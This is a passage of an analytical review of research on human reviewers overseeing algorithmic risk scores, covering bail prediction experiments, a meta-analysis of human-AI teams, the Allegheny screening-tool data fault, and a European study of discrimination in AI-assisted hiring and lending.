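With no weight on the human, this equals a². Its slope at that point is 2a(qh − a), so a little human weight reduces the error only if

q < a / h

If the person is as accurate as the algorithm, a / h is 1 and almost any difference in their errors makes blending their predictions worthwhile. The less accurate the person is, the less their errors can overlap with the algorithm's before blending stops helping.

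The average rewards in the 2018 study, 0.756 for people alone and 0.807 for the score, correspond to average squared errors (Brier losses) of 0.244 and 0.193. The square roots are h = 0.494 and a = 0.439, so human judgment could have improved the score only if q was below a threshold of about 0.89.

This test is harder to pass than the 0.89 threshold suggests, because q is the correlation between the forecasters' errors, not their opinions. Much of the error in predicting a yes-or-no event comes from chance, which affects every forecaster. Suppose a man's true risk of missing court is 30%, and one forecaster predicts 30% while another predicts 40%. If he misses court, their predictions are too low by 70 and 60 percentage points. If he appears, both are too high. The forecasters disagree about him, but their errors are in the same direction either way, which pushes q up.

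Suppose the score made the best possible use of the recorded facts. Its entire loss of 0.193 would then come from variation in outcomes that nobody could predict from the file. The person's errors would include the same variation plus her own mistakes, which would be unrelated to it. The average product of the two errors would be 0.193, and q would be 0.193 / (0.439 × 0.494), or 0.89. That is exactly the threshold, so giving her opinion any weight would make the predictions worse. The actual score was cruder, so it probably left some room for improvement, but there is no reason to think it left much.

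Giving some weight to a reviewer's prediction alongside the score helps if, on average, outcomes differ from the score in the same direction as her prediction does. Violations should be more common than the score implies when she goes above it, and rarer when she goes below it. Private information could produce overrides like these. For example, a judge who learns that a defendant's sister will drive him to court has a reason to predict a lower risk than the score, based on information the model could not have used.

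Even a reviewer who meets the condition can lose by trusting herself too much. Suppose q were 0.80, comfortably below the threshold.

| Weight on the human | Average reward of the blend |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.807 |
| 20% | 0.811 |
| 40% | 0.808 |
| 60% | 0.798 |
| 100% | 0.756 |

The best blend gains only 0.004, and any weight above about 43% does worse than the score alone. A reviewer has no obvious way to know that limit.

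The 2018 result suggests that participants lost accuracy by using the score inconsistently as well as by giving it too little weight. The score moved their average prediction 61% of the way toward it, as if they had given their own view a weight of 39%. If they had applied that weight steadily, they should have closed about 85% of the gap in reward between people alone and the algorithm, even with nothing to add to the score. (In that case, the share of the gap that remains is w², where w is the weight on their own view, and 0.39² is 0.15.) They closed 59% of it, which is close to what would happen if people adopted the score in 61% of cases, chosen at random, and ignored it in the rest. The comparison is rough, because the influence figure comes from averages over different people and leaves out some defendants.

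### Advice that changes few answers

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) studied how people treat a risk tool's advice. They used 50 of the Broward County cases from Dressel and Farid's study and built their own tool, a logistic regression model that was right about 68% of the time. Participants read a description, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and rated their confidence. They then saw the tool's yes-or-no prediction and a reminder of its 68% accuracy, and answered again.

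The advice had only a small effect. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases. The changes leaned toward predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected this because criminal procedure presumes innocence, but the tool also leaned that way. It predicted that 18 of the 50 defendants would reoffend, and 24 did.

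The 7% figure may understate how readily participants followed the tool. They had a reason to change an answer only when the tool disagreed with it. If that happened in 30% of cases, for example, a 7% rate of change would mean that they switched in nearly a quarter of the disagreements. Yes-or-no answers also don't record smaller changes in a participant's estimate, as the Pennsylvania study showed. The 7% is therefore compatible with the much larger influence in the 2018 study, where participants gave percentages and saw the score from the start.

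Still, participants would probably have gained by changing more answers. The published counts imply that the tool was wrong on 12 of these 50 cases, including nine where it failed to predict reoffending, so its accuracy was 76%. The researchers had told participants it was 68%, its accuracy on the wider dataset.

In a second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback didn't make them more likely to follow the advice, even when the early advice was mostly correct. Lin and colleagues had found that feedback improves people's own predictions, but apparently it doesn't also help them learn when to defer to a tool.

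In the third study, participants became more responsive to the tool's advice when they were paid to agree with it, but not when they were paid for correct answers or for avoiding false positives or false negatives. So they were able to follow the advice but chose not to, even when they were paid for accuracy. A court could hardly pay reviewers to agree with the score, since a reviewer who earns more by agreeing is no longer checking it.

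### The pattern across 106 experiments

The same result appears well outside criminal justice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many separate studies, covering 106 experiments from 74 papers and 370 effect sizes. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The 2018 pretrial study and the work of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fall outside those dates, so the meta-analysis is largely a separate check on them.

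To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the typical spread among participants. People with an algorithm did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the algorithm (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average conceals a sharp split.

| Better when working alone | Combination compared with the better one (g) |
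|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| Algorithm | −0.54 |

In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people with an algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone on one task and better on another, under the same design. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the algorithm was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the algorithm 69%. At identifying birds, the algorithm was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the algorithm 90%.

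Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The blending calculation suggests another possible reason. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the sample, and reviewers tend to give their own opinion considerable weight, which greatly reduces accuracy when they predict worse than the score but does little harm otherwise. The meta-analysis can't separate the two explanations.

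Criminal risk scores usually predict better than people do, at least when the people are lay participants, so a person using a score seems likely to predict worse than the score alone. Combinations of people and algorithms also did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a judge does when choosing between release and detention. But results varied enormously between experiments, and the factors that the researchers examined explain only part of the variation. The average includes tasks involving X-rays, hotel reviews and birds, so it is weak evidence about any particular court. The estimate of how much an algorithm improves people's performance may also be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies showing an improvement. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the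 two.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a follow-up that covers newer systems. It uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and is intended to stay up to date automatically. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. People working with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers).

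This extends the pattern to generative AI but adds no direct evidence about risk scores, because the researchers excluded experiments with simple predictive models. The automated method also needs more checking, since the researchers reviewed only 30 papers at each stage themselves and call this a sanity check.

### Information outside the file

The main objection to the risk-score experiments is that participants saw little information that the model lacked, so they didn't have the advantage that might justify using a reviewer.

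The blending calculation shows that the objection is serious, because someone who reads only the file has almost no chance of improving on a score that already uses the file well, however clever she is. An experiment that gives reviewers only the file was never likely to find them clearly beating a good score. The best they could realistically do was match the score by copying it. The finding that they fell well short of matching it is still informative, but it concerns how people handle the information they share with the model.

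Private information helps only if the reviewer can tell it apart from noise. In an invented example, a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 30% risk of missing court, and 30 of them miss it. Twenty of the 100 live with a relative who will drive them to court, which isn't in the file, and their true risk is 10%. The risk for the other 80 is 35%.

A judge who learns about the relatives lowers her estimate for those 20 people to 10% and leaves the rest at 30%. The average reward rises from 0.790 to 0.798. If she also lowers her estimate to 10% for 20 of the others because they were polite in court, which has nothing to do with their risk, the average reward falls to 0.786. That is lower than if she had followed the score for everyone, even though half of her overrides were based on a real insight.

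Several findings suggest that real officials have trouble with this. Lin and colleagues' participants gained almost nothing from additional facts, though all of them were relevant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges' bail decisions, concludes that judges appear to treat noise as signal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in that research, a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model captures how judges usually respond to the recorded facts and leaves out whatever else they noticed about a particular defendant. If those observations had been mostly useful, leaving them out should have made the decisions worse. The comparison depends, however, on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

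Reviewers may also ignore much of the information available to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Holsinger and colleagues report that when officers who supervise offenders override a risk tool, they mostly move people to stricter supervision, and that the new classification usually predicts reoffending less well than the tool's.

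These findings don't show that private information is worthless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that some judges outperform an algorithm's recommendations, possibly because they are better at identifying relevant facts. Researchers can't identify such judges or estimate how common they are from a laboratory study that gives everyone the same short profile.

It is also hard to know how far results from laypeople apply to professionals. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople because judges differ in their experience with risk tools and in their local legal culture, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest treating lay performance as a benchmark for experts. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between participant types, but the 2026 one found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

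In laboratory experiments, people usually predict less accurately than a reasonably good model that has the same facts, and showing them the model's score closes only part of the gap. A legislature therefore can't assume that a reviewer will improve on a score just by reading the same file.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong standard for a safeguard. Vaccaro and colleagues name bail as a setting where rare errors can be extremely harmful, so including people could make sense even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent enough of those errors. The 2018 and Pennsylvania experiments could not detect such a benefit because a mistake about a shoplifter counted the same as a mistake about someone who went on to kill, and the records contained no planted errors for participants to catch.

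## Whether reviewers notice when a score is wrong

Reviewers can prevent rare, serious mistakes only if they can tell which scores are wrong. Organisations that install a tool often assume they can. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns organisations not to assume that human operators will always detect anomalies. Whether reviewers notice a wrong score depends on the kind of error and on what other information they can see.

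### Three ways for a score to be wrong

The whole model may be poor. Suppose a county adopts a tool built on another county's records, and at every score its defendants miss court much more often than the other county's did. No single score looks odd, so someone can discover the problem only by comparing many scores with what the defendants went on to do.

A sound model can also give one person the wrong score. The bicycle thief from the earlier example has a high score for failure to appear partly because he missed a hearing last year. If he missed it because he was in hospital, his real risk is probably lower than his score implies. To catch this error, a reviewer needs a fact that the model lacks and must judge correctly how much it changes the risk. The outcome alone can't show that a score was wrong, because three in ten people with a correct score of 30% will miss court.

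Finally, a sound model can produce a wrong score from wrong inputs, as when a clerk forgets to enter the thief's pending charge. To notice this kind of error, the reviewer needs to learn the true facts from a source other than the one that supplied the tool's inputs, and she needs a rough idea of the score those facts should produce. She doesn't have to predict better than the model or know how earlier cases turned out.

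### What a few dozen cases can reveal

Reviewers might hope to learn from experience how far to trust a score. Suppose a reviewer learns the outcome of every case and works out the score's Brier reward each time. The rewards jump around from case to case. As an illustration, assume that the rewards for single cases have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of about 0.25. The average over n cases then has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of

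0.25 / √n

For 25 cases this is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05.

The risk score in the 2018 pretrial study averaged 0.807, while answering 50% every time gets 0.75. Over 25 cases, that gap of 0.057 is barely more than one standard error. Chance would push the score's average below 0.75 about one time in eight, and the reviewer would conclude that a useful score was worthless. Entering 30% for everyone would have averaged about 0.79. To tell that apart from the score's 0.81, the reviewer would need 625 cases to get the standard error down to 0.01, half the gap. She would need fewer if she compared both forecasts on the same defendants, because much of the luck would affect both equally, but she would have to keep records and do the arithmetic.

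A reviewer would notice a grossly broken score sooner, and much more easily, than a mediocre one. If five people in a row with scores of 60% all came to court, the reviewer would have reason to be suspicious, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if the scores were accurate.

Real reviewers have even less evidence of a score's accuracy, because they often never learn the outcomes. Participants in the 2018 study, who saw no outcomes, could not rate the score's accuracy. Detecting a poor model is therefore a job for an institution that collects thousands of outcomes.

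### Reviewers who have only the file

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people correct the least accurate recommendations. In autumn 2021 they recruited 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Each participant predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a national maths test, using profiles that gave nine facts about each student, such as family background, favourite subject and region.

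Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had matched the two sources to within 2 percentiles of each other and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. In one randomly assigned group of 108 people, the recommendation automatically became the final prediction. The other 184 people saw the recommendation already filled in and could change it. Participants earned more for accurate predictions but got no feedback during the task.

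The people who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time. Human review made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not change the recommendations (p = 0.04).

Sele and Chugunova then looked at the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
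|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of a change, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

Participants intervened less often when the recommendation was furthest off, and when they did intervene, they changed it less. Both differences were statistically significant. The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person, so undue faith in algorithms can't explain it.

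Sele and Chugunova fairly conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but the participants had little chance of succeeding. A reasonable recommendation is 26 percentiles off when a student does much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and participants had only the profile. Without more information, they could at best be expected to intervene equally often on good and bad recommendations. They intervened slightly more often on good ones, which may be because of how the recommendations looked. Participants were also more likely to leave very high and very low recommendations alone.

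Judges have more information than this, but it can draw their attention to the wrong cases. In bail research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. Such a judge would tend to override a score because of the charge, whether or not the score was wrong.

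### Evidence that contradicts the advice

Participants had an easier task in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), because the evidence they saw plainly contradicted the wrong advice. In the first of two experiments, 150 laypeople from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all pointed toward innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high, and also saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system. That rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

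The researchers varied when people gave their own judgment. One group gave it first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The other group confirmed or modified the rating first, then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The table shows how many people agreed with the witnesses in the third case.

| Order | Own judgment right | Right when confirming or modifying the rating |
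|---|---|---|
| Judgment first (74 people) | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| AI rating first (76 people) | 36.8% | 34.2% |

People who judged before seeing the wrong rating were 66.2% accurate, compared with 36.8% for those who had already seen it. The gap shows how much the wrong rating reduced accuracy, but it doesn't show that judging first protects people. Once the first group saw the rating, many who had been right moved away from the right answer, and the group's accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%.

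Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, either by confirming it or by choosing the same answer themselves. The published counts imply that 67 people picked "medium", more than the 58 who sided with the witnesses. The wrong advice apparently led more people to hedge than to switch sides. In a real court, a "medium" rating could still harm a defendant, for example by leading to stricter conditions of release.

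The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with a wrong rating. Participants judged the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements to make the right answer obvious. When the witness statements pointed to innocence, people who had already seen the wrong rating gave an average of 28.2, against 18.1 for people who had not. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Wrong ratings moved judgments by about 10 points even in these easy cases. Correct ratings made no significant difference, although they had clearly helped in the first experiment.

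Again, judging first gave no lasting protection. When participants confirmed or modified the wrong ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first and 29.5% of the others were right in all three cases. This is a demanding measure, because someone who is right two-thirds of the time would get all three right only about 30% of the time.

The experiment is closer to a case where a score has wrong inputs and the reviewer holds the contrary evidence than to one where a sound model is wrong about one person. Witness statements can settle whether a defendant looks guilty, but nothing in a file can show for certain whether someone will miss court next month. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. They cite a report that officials there disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, far less often than participants rejected the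 wrong ratings. They don't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that officials seldom have evidence as one-sided as seven agreeing witnesses.

### The fault in the Allegheny tool

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how call screeners in Allegheny County responded when a software fault showed them wrong scores. No researcher could ethically have set up this test, because the screeners were handling real reports about children.

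The fault affected the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimated both the child's risk of removal and the chance of another report about the child. Screeners saw whichever score was higher. If the removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

After the tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated some scores from incorrect data. No one noticed the fault until later. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each screener saw with one recalculated from the correct records. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off. The data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the launch. The researchers excluded cases in which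 the screener had no choice, such as those where the law required an investigation.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and around 30% of those whose score was correct or too high. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated all three groups equally often. Screeners were about equally likely to investigate families who should have had the mandatory label whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

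Screeners did this while using the tool. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the families who should have had the mandatory label, up from 58% of comparable families before it. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families they chose to investigate.

Investigators' decisions also suggest that the screeners were responding to real differences between families. Investigators don't see the score, so their decisions are a partly independent check. Among investigated families in the same band of displayed scores, from 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

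Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They were more likely to override the mandatory label when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the families who had it by mistake, compared with 66% of all families who had it.

The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when this took extra effort. Screeners may also fear missing a child in danger more than they fear a needless visit. An earlier study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite examined how judges in Maryland responded to sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. The judges, by contrast,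 tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Why the screeners could do it

The fault in the Allegheny tool corrupted the model's inputs but left the county's own records intact. A screener who looked up the family could see a history that the tool had counted as zero, and she had also heard the call. She could therefore catch the error without being better than the model at forecasting. A layperson in a laboratory experiment sees only a short profile. If the same wrong entry is used in both the profile and the score, the participant sees no discrepancy between them.

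The screeners also knew how to read the records because they had done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch, who have always had a score on the screen, would do as well, but they don't have the data to tell.

The screeners may not have noticed that any given score was wrong. They would have produced the same pattern if they had weighed the call and the records as usual and treated the score as one more piece of evidence. They apparently didn't discover the fault in the software, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the tool had displayed its inputs. This kind of review protects some families from a bad score without alerting anyone that the software needs fixing.

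The study's benchmark is also imperfect, because a recalculated score shows what the model should have produced, not how much danger a child was in. Some recalculated scores also differed from the displayed ones because officials had updated the records, for example by naming a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to the update, the new score might match the screener's decision partly because of that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such updates probably changed scores less than the false zeros did.

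### Recent tests of professionals

Some evidence suggests that professionals catch errors more often than laypeople, but it is not conclusive. Nine of the studies covered by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. But these studies differed in many other ways. Newer experiments, none of which involved judges and risk scores, show that professionals miss errors too.

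Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggested answer to every question, supposedly from a chatbot. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

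Caseworkers in the control group, who saw no suggestions, got 49% of the questions right. On the easiest questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would have got right on their own. They also rejected correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were always correct got only 65% right, when they could have got 100% by copying. Suggestions still helped on balance, and even the least accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' average to 57%.

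These caseworkers were answering questions about rules, which have correct answers, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Unlike the Allegheny screeners, they had no second source to check the advice against, only their professional knowledge. This may explain why a wrong suggestion did so much harm, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Reviewers may still miss a wrong score when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, randomly labelled as coming from a person or from AI. The experts were working teachers in Greece, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label was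 AI. The work and the wrong mark were the same under both labels, so the label alone made the teachers worse at correcting the error.

Evidence from lending is more encouraging. *The Power of Disagreement* is a field experiment in which loan evaluators reviewed recommendations from an algorithm that was already highly accurate. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu says that the evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone, because the evaluators corrected a small number of the algorithm's mistakes. They did this best when they could see the main factors behind a recommendation and noticed that these seemed contradictory. Showing the factors hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm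 too often made decisions worse.

This is some evidence that professionals can catch a sound model's errors about individual people, at least when there are visible signs of them. *Second Opinions*, a study of the online lender LendingClub, also supports this. The company randomly selected some borrowers for human verification, and the reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's predictions.

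Reviewers can also avoid the effects of a wrong score by giving scores very little weight, but then they can't gain much from accurate ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–2022 admissions cycle. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, which put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

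## Whether reviewers treat groups alike when they use a score

Reviewers who depart from only some scores may, deliberately or not, do so differently for men and women, or for rich and poor defendants. People with the same score then get different results. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. To find out whether oversight provides that protection, researchers have to test whether reviewers prevent biased scores from doing harm and whether reviewers add bias of their own.

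### Two routes to unequal results

Two invented groups, A and B, each have the same 100 cases as the earlier table: 40 people with a 15% risk of missing court, 40 with a 30% risk and 20 with a 60% risk. The court detains anyone with a score of 60% unless the reviewer decides otherwise.

Human review can leave the bias in a score uncorrected. Suppose the tool wrongly gives a score of 60% to ten of the people in group A whose real risk is 30%. It now flags 30 people in group A and 20 in group B, although the groups are equally risky. A reviewer who follows every score detains all of them. If she releases a fifth of the flagged people in each group, without knowing which scores are wrong, 24 people in group A and 16 in group B stay in jail. She has treated the groups alike, but people in group A are still one and a half times as likely to be detained. To close the gap, she would have to work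 out which ten scores are wrong, and reviewers who have only the file are bad at that.

A reviewer can also produce unequal results by overriding a fair score differently for different groups. Suppose the tool scores everyone correctly, but the reviewer, for reasons unrelated to anyone's real risk, detains ten people in group A with a 30% risk score and releases five in group B with a 60% score.

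| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 20 | 20 |
| Added by the reviewer | 10 | 0 |
| Released by the reviewer | 0 | 5 |
| Detained | 30 | 15 |
| Detained but would have appeared | 15 | 6 |

The reviewer agreed with the score in 185 of 200 cases and still detained twice as many people from group A. An audit would find nothing wrong with the tool, and her low override count would suggest that she rarely interferes.

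A reviewer can treat groups differently without thinking about group membership. In the 2018 pretrial study, participants' overrides raised the predicted risk of Black defendants more often, apparently in part because participants counted prior convictions twice. Uneven overrides can also help a disadvantaged group, as they seem to have done when call screeners in Allegheny County narrowed racial gaps.

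If reviewers treat groups differently when they use a score, that doesn't show that the score widened the gap, since the same reviewers might have produced a bigger gap without it.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested both routes in one experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They wanted professionals to choose among real people with real money at stake, so they first needed applicants.

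In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 adults in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, the applicants added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and managed 61 sums on average. For the lending scenario, they played a trust game. Each applicant would receive a "loan" of 100 points, which would grow to 300, and had to say how much of the 300 they would give back, if any. On average they returned 108 points.

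The trust game is very different from a bank loan. Borrowers who default often can't pay, and they face consequences for defaulting, whereas a player who returned nothing preferred to keep the money. So the "lending" results are about professionals' guesses of how honest or generous a stranger is, which is only part of what a loan officer tries to judge.

The researchers then used the applicants' records to train two models for each scenario. All four were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The "generic" AIs used six facts about each applicant: age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score" drawn from questions about motivation and self-confidence. They favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AIs used the same facts except gender and nationality.

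Calling the second AI fair slightly overstates what it does. Gaudeul and colleagues first tried software that corrects for bias by changing the weight of each training record, but they couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they left both out instead. This stops the AI from giving anyone a better grade for being a man, but it doesn't guarantee equal results for men and women, who may also differ in income, for example.

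Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries were the reviewers. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or in nationality, but not both. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had actually done. Pay averaged about €6.00 in human resources and €4.40 in banking.

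Before choosing, the professionals said which characteristics mattered to them and whom they preferred. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and 10% said the same of nationality. Just over half (51%) preferred men, and 60% preferred Germans.

Professionals with an AI saw a grade for each fact about an applicant and an overall grade, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers told those with the generic AI that its grades took account of gender and nationality, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told those with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate. A quiz question checked that participants understood this. Few reviewers get such a clear warning at work, so human oversight had a better chance of working in this experiment than usual.

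### What the professionals did with the advice

Even without an AI, the professionals chose a woman over a similar man about 54% of the time (the regression coefficient of 0.042 added to an even 50%). Male and female professionals both favoured female applicants, although slightly more than half of the professionals had said they preferred men.

The professionals favoured applicants from their own country by 3.5 percentage points. Italians also faced a penalty of 2.8 points regardless of who was choosing, although it was not statistically significant. Together, these figures mean that a German professional choosing between an Italian and a similar German picked the Italian about 44% of the time, while an Italian professional did so about 51% of the time, so the home bias came mostly from the Germans. The bias was also partly unacknowledged, since it remained after the researchers accounted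 for people's stated preferences.

With an AI, the pattern changed.

| Arrangement | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Women favoured | Germans favoured, mainly by German professionals |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | German professionals still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Choices moved toward men | Italians chosen less often |

Both the AI and the reviewers contributed to unequal results in this experiment. The generic AI's preference for Germans carried over into reviewers' decisions, even those of professionals who knew about it. The fair AI had no preference between Germans and Italians, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

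The fair AI reduced a gender bias against men. The generic AI shifted choices toward men, but the conference paper and the full report differ on whether this left women at a disadvantage overall. According to the conference paper, the generic AI turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The results section of the full report says that it reduced discrimination against men, and describes a reversal only among male professionals.

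Gaudeul and colleagues expected professionals to follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but they didn't. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the team that ran the study, the EU Policy Lab treats the result as a sign that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

But the professionals followed neither AI very much. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The finding that they were equally likely to follow either AI therefore mostly reflects how often they ignored both. The generic AI still affected who was chosen because its small influence was always in the same direction. The effects could be much larger in a court or bank whose reviewers relied on a biased score as heavily as participants did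 in the 2018 study.

The generic AI put far more weight on gender than on nationality. Surprisingly, its nationality grades clearly moved choices toward Germans, while its gender grades had only a marginal effect. Perhaps the professionals were more alert to sex discrimination, or their own preference for women worked against the advice. The study can't separate these explanations.

The researchers also conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences, but their evidence for this is inconsistent. At one point they report that the AI's bias against Italians changed the choices of Italian professionals more than those of Germans, who were already biased. A few pages later they describe the opposite. The conclusion may be right, but it needs better support.

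### Can a fair score make discrimination more precise?

The experiment also tested an argument by the economist T. A. Khan that unbiased advice could increase discrimination by correcting mistakes that sometimes help the group an employer disfavors. Suppose an employer prefers men and hires a woman only if she seems better by at least 2. A woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6. An accurate AI shows the employer that the gap is 1, so he hires the man. Without the AI, he might guess 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, and hire her.

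If this happened in the experiment, the professionals' stated preferences should have affected their choices more when they had an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the preferences mattered about equally in all three groups. This is only mildly reassuring, because advice that people mostly ignore can't make their judgments much more precise. Khan's argument could still apply where reviewers take a score seriously.

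### Did the professionals lose by ignoring the advice?

The applicants the AI recommended did better on average than those the professionals chose. When bankers used the generic AI, the applicants they chose returned an average of 110 points, and those the AI recommended returned 120. With the fair AI, the figures were 107 and 115. The differences were smaller in human resources, where the figures were 60 and 65 sums with the generic AI and 60 and 61 with the fair AI. Professionals without an AI did no better than random selection, and having an AI did not improve their results.

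These figures probably overstate the AI's performance. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals later chose among, and did not set aside a separate group for testing. They used cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, but they acknowledge that the results may overstate how well the models would do with new people. The generic banking model correctly predicted 92% of the time whether someone would be among the most generous 30%, using facts such as age and income. COMPAS is far less accurate at predicting reoffending. Some of the models' apparent accuracy could come from fitting patterns specific to these applicants.

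This weakness affects the discrimination results less, because the professionals saw grades and could not check whether the model behind them had memorised its data. It does affect how much money a professional seemed to give up to avoid discriminating. The generic AI's advice appeared to be worth more than the fair AI's, but with new applicants that difference might have been smaller or absent.

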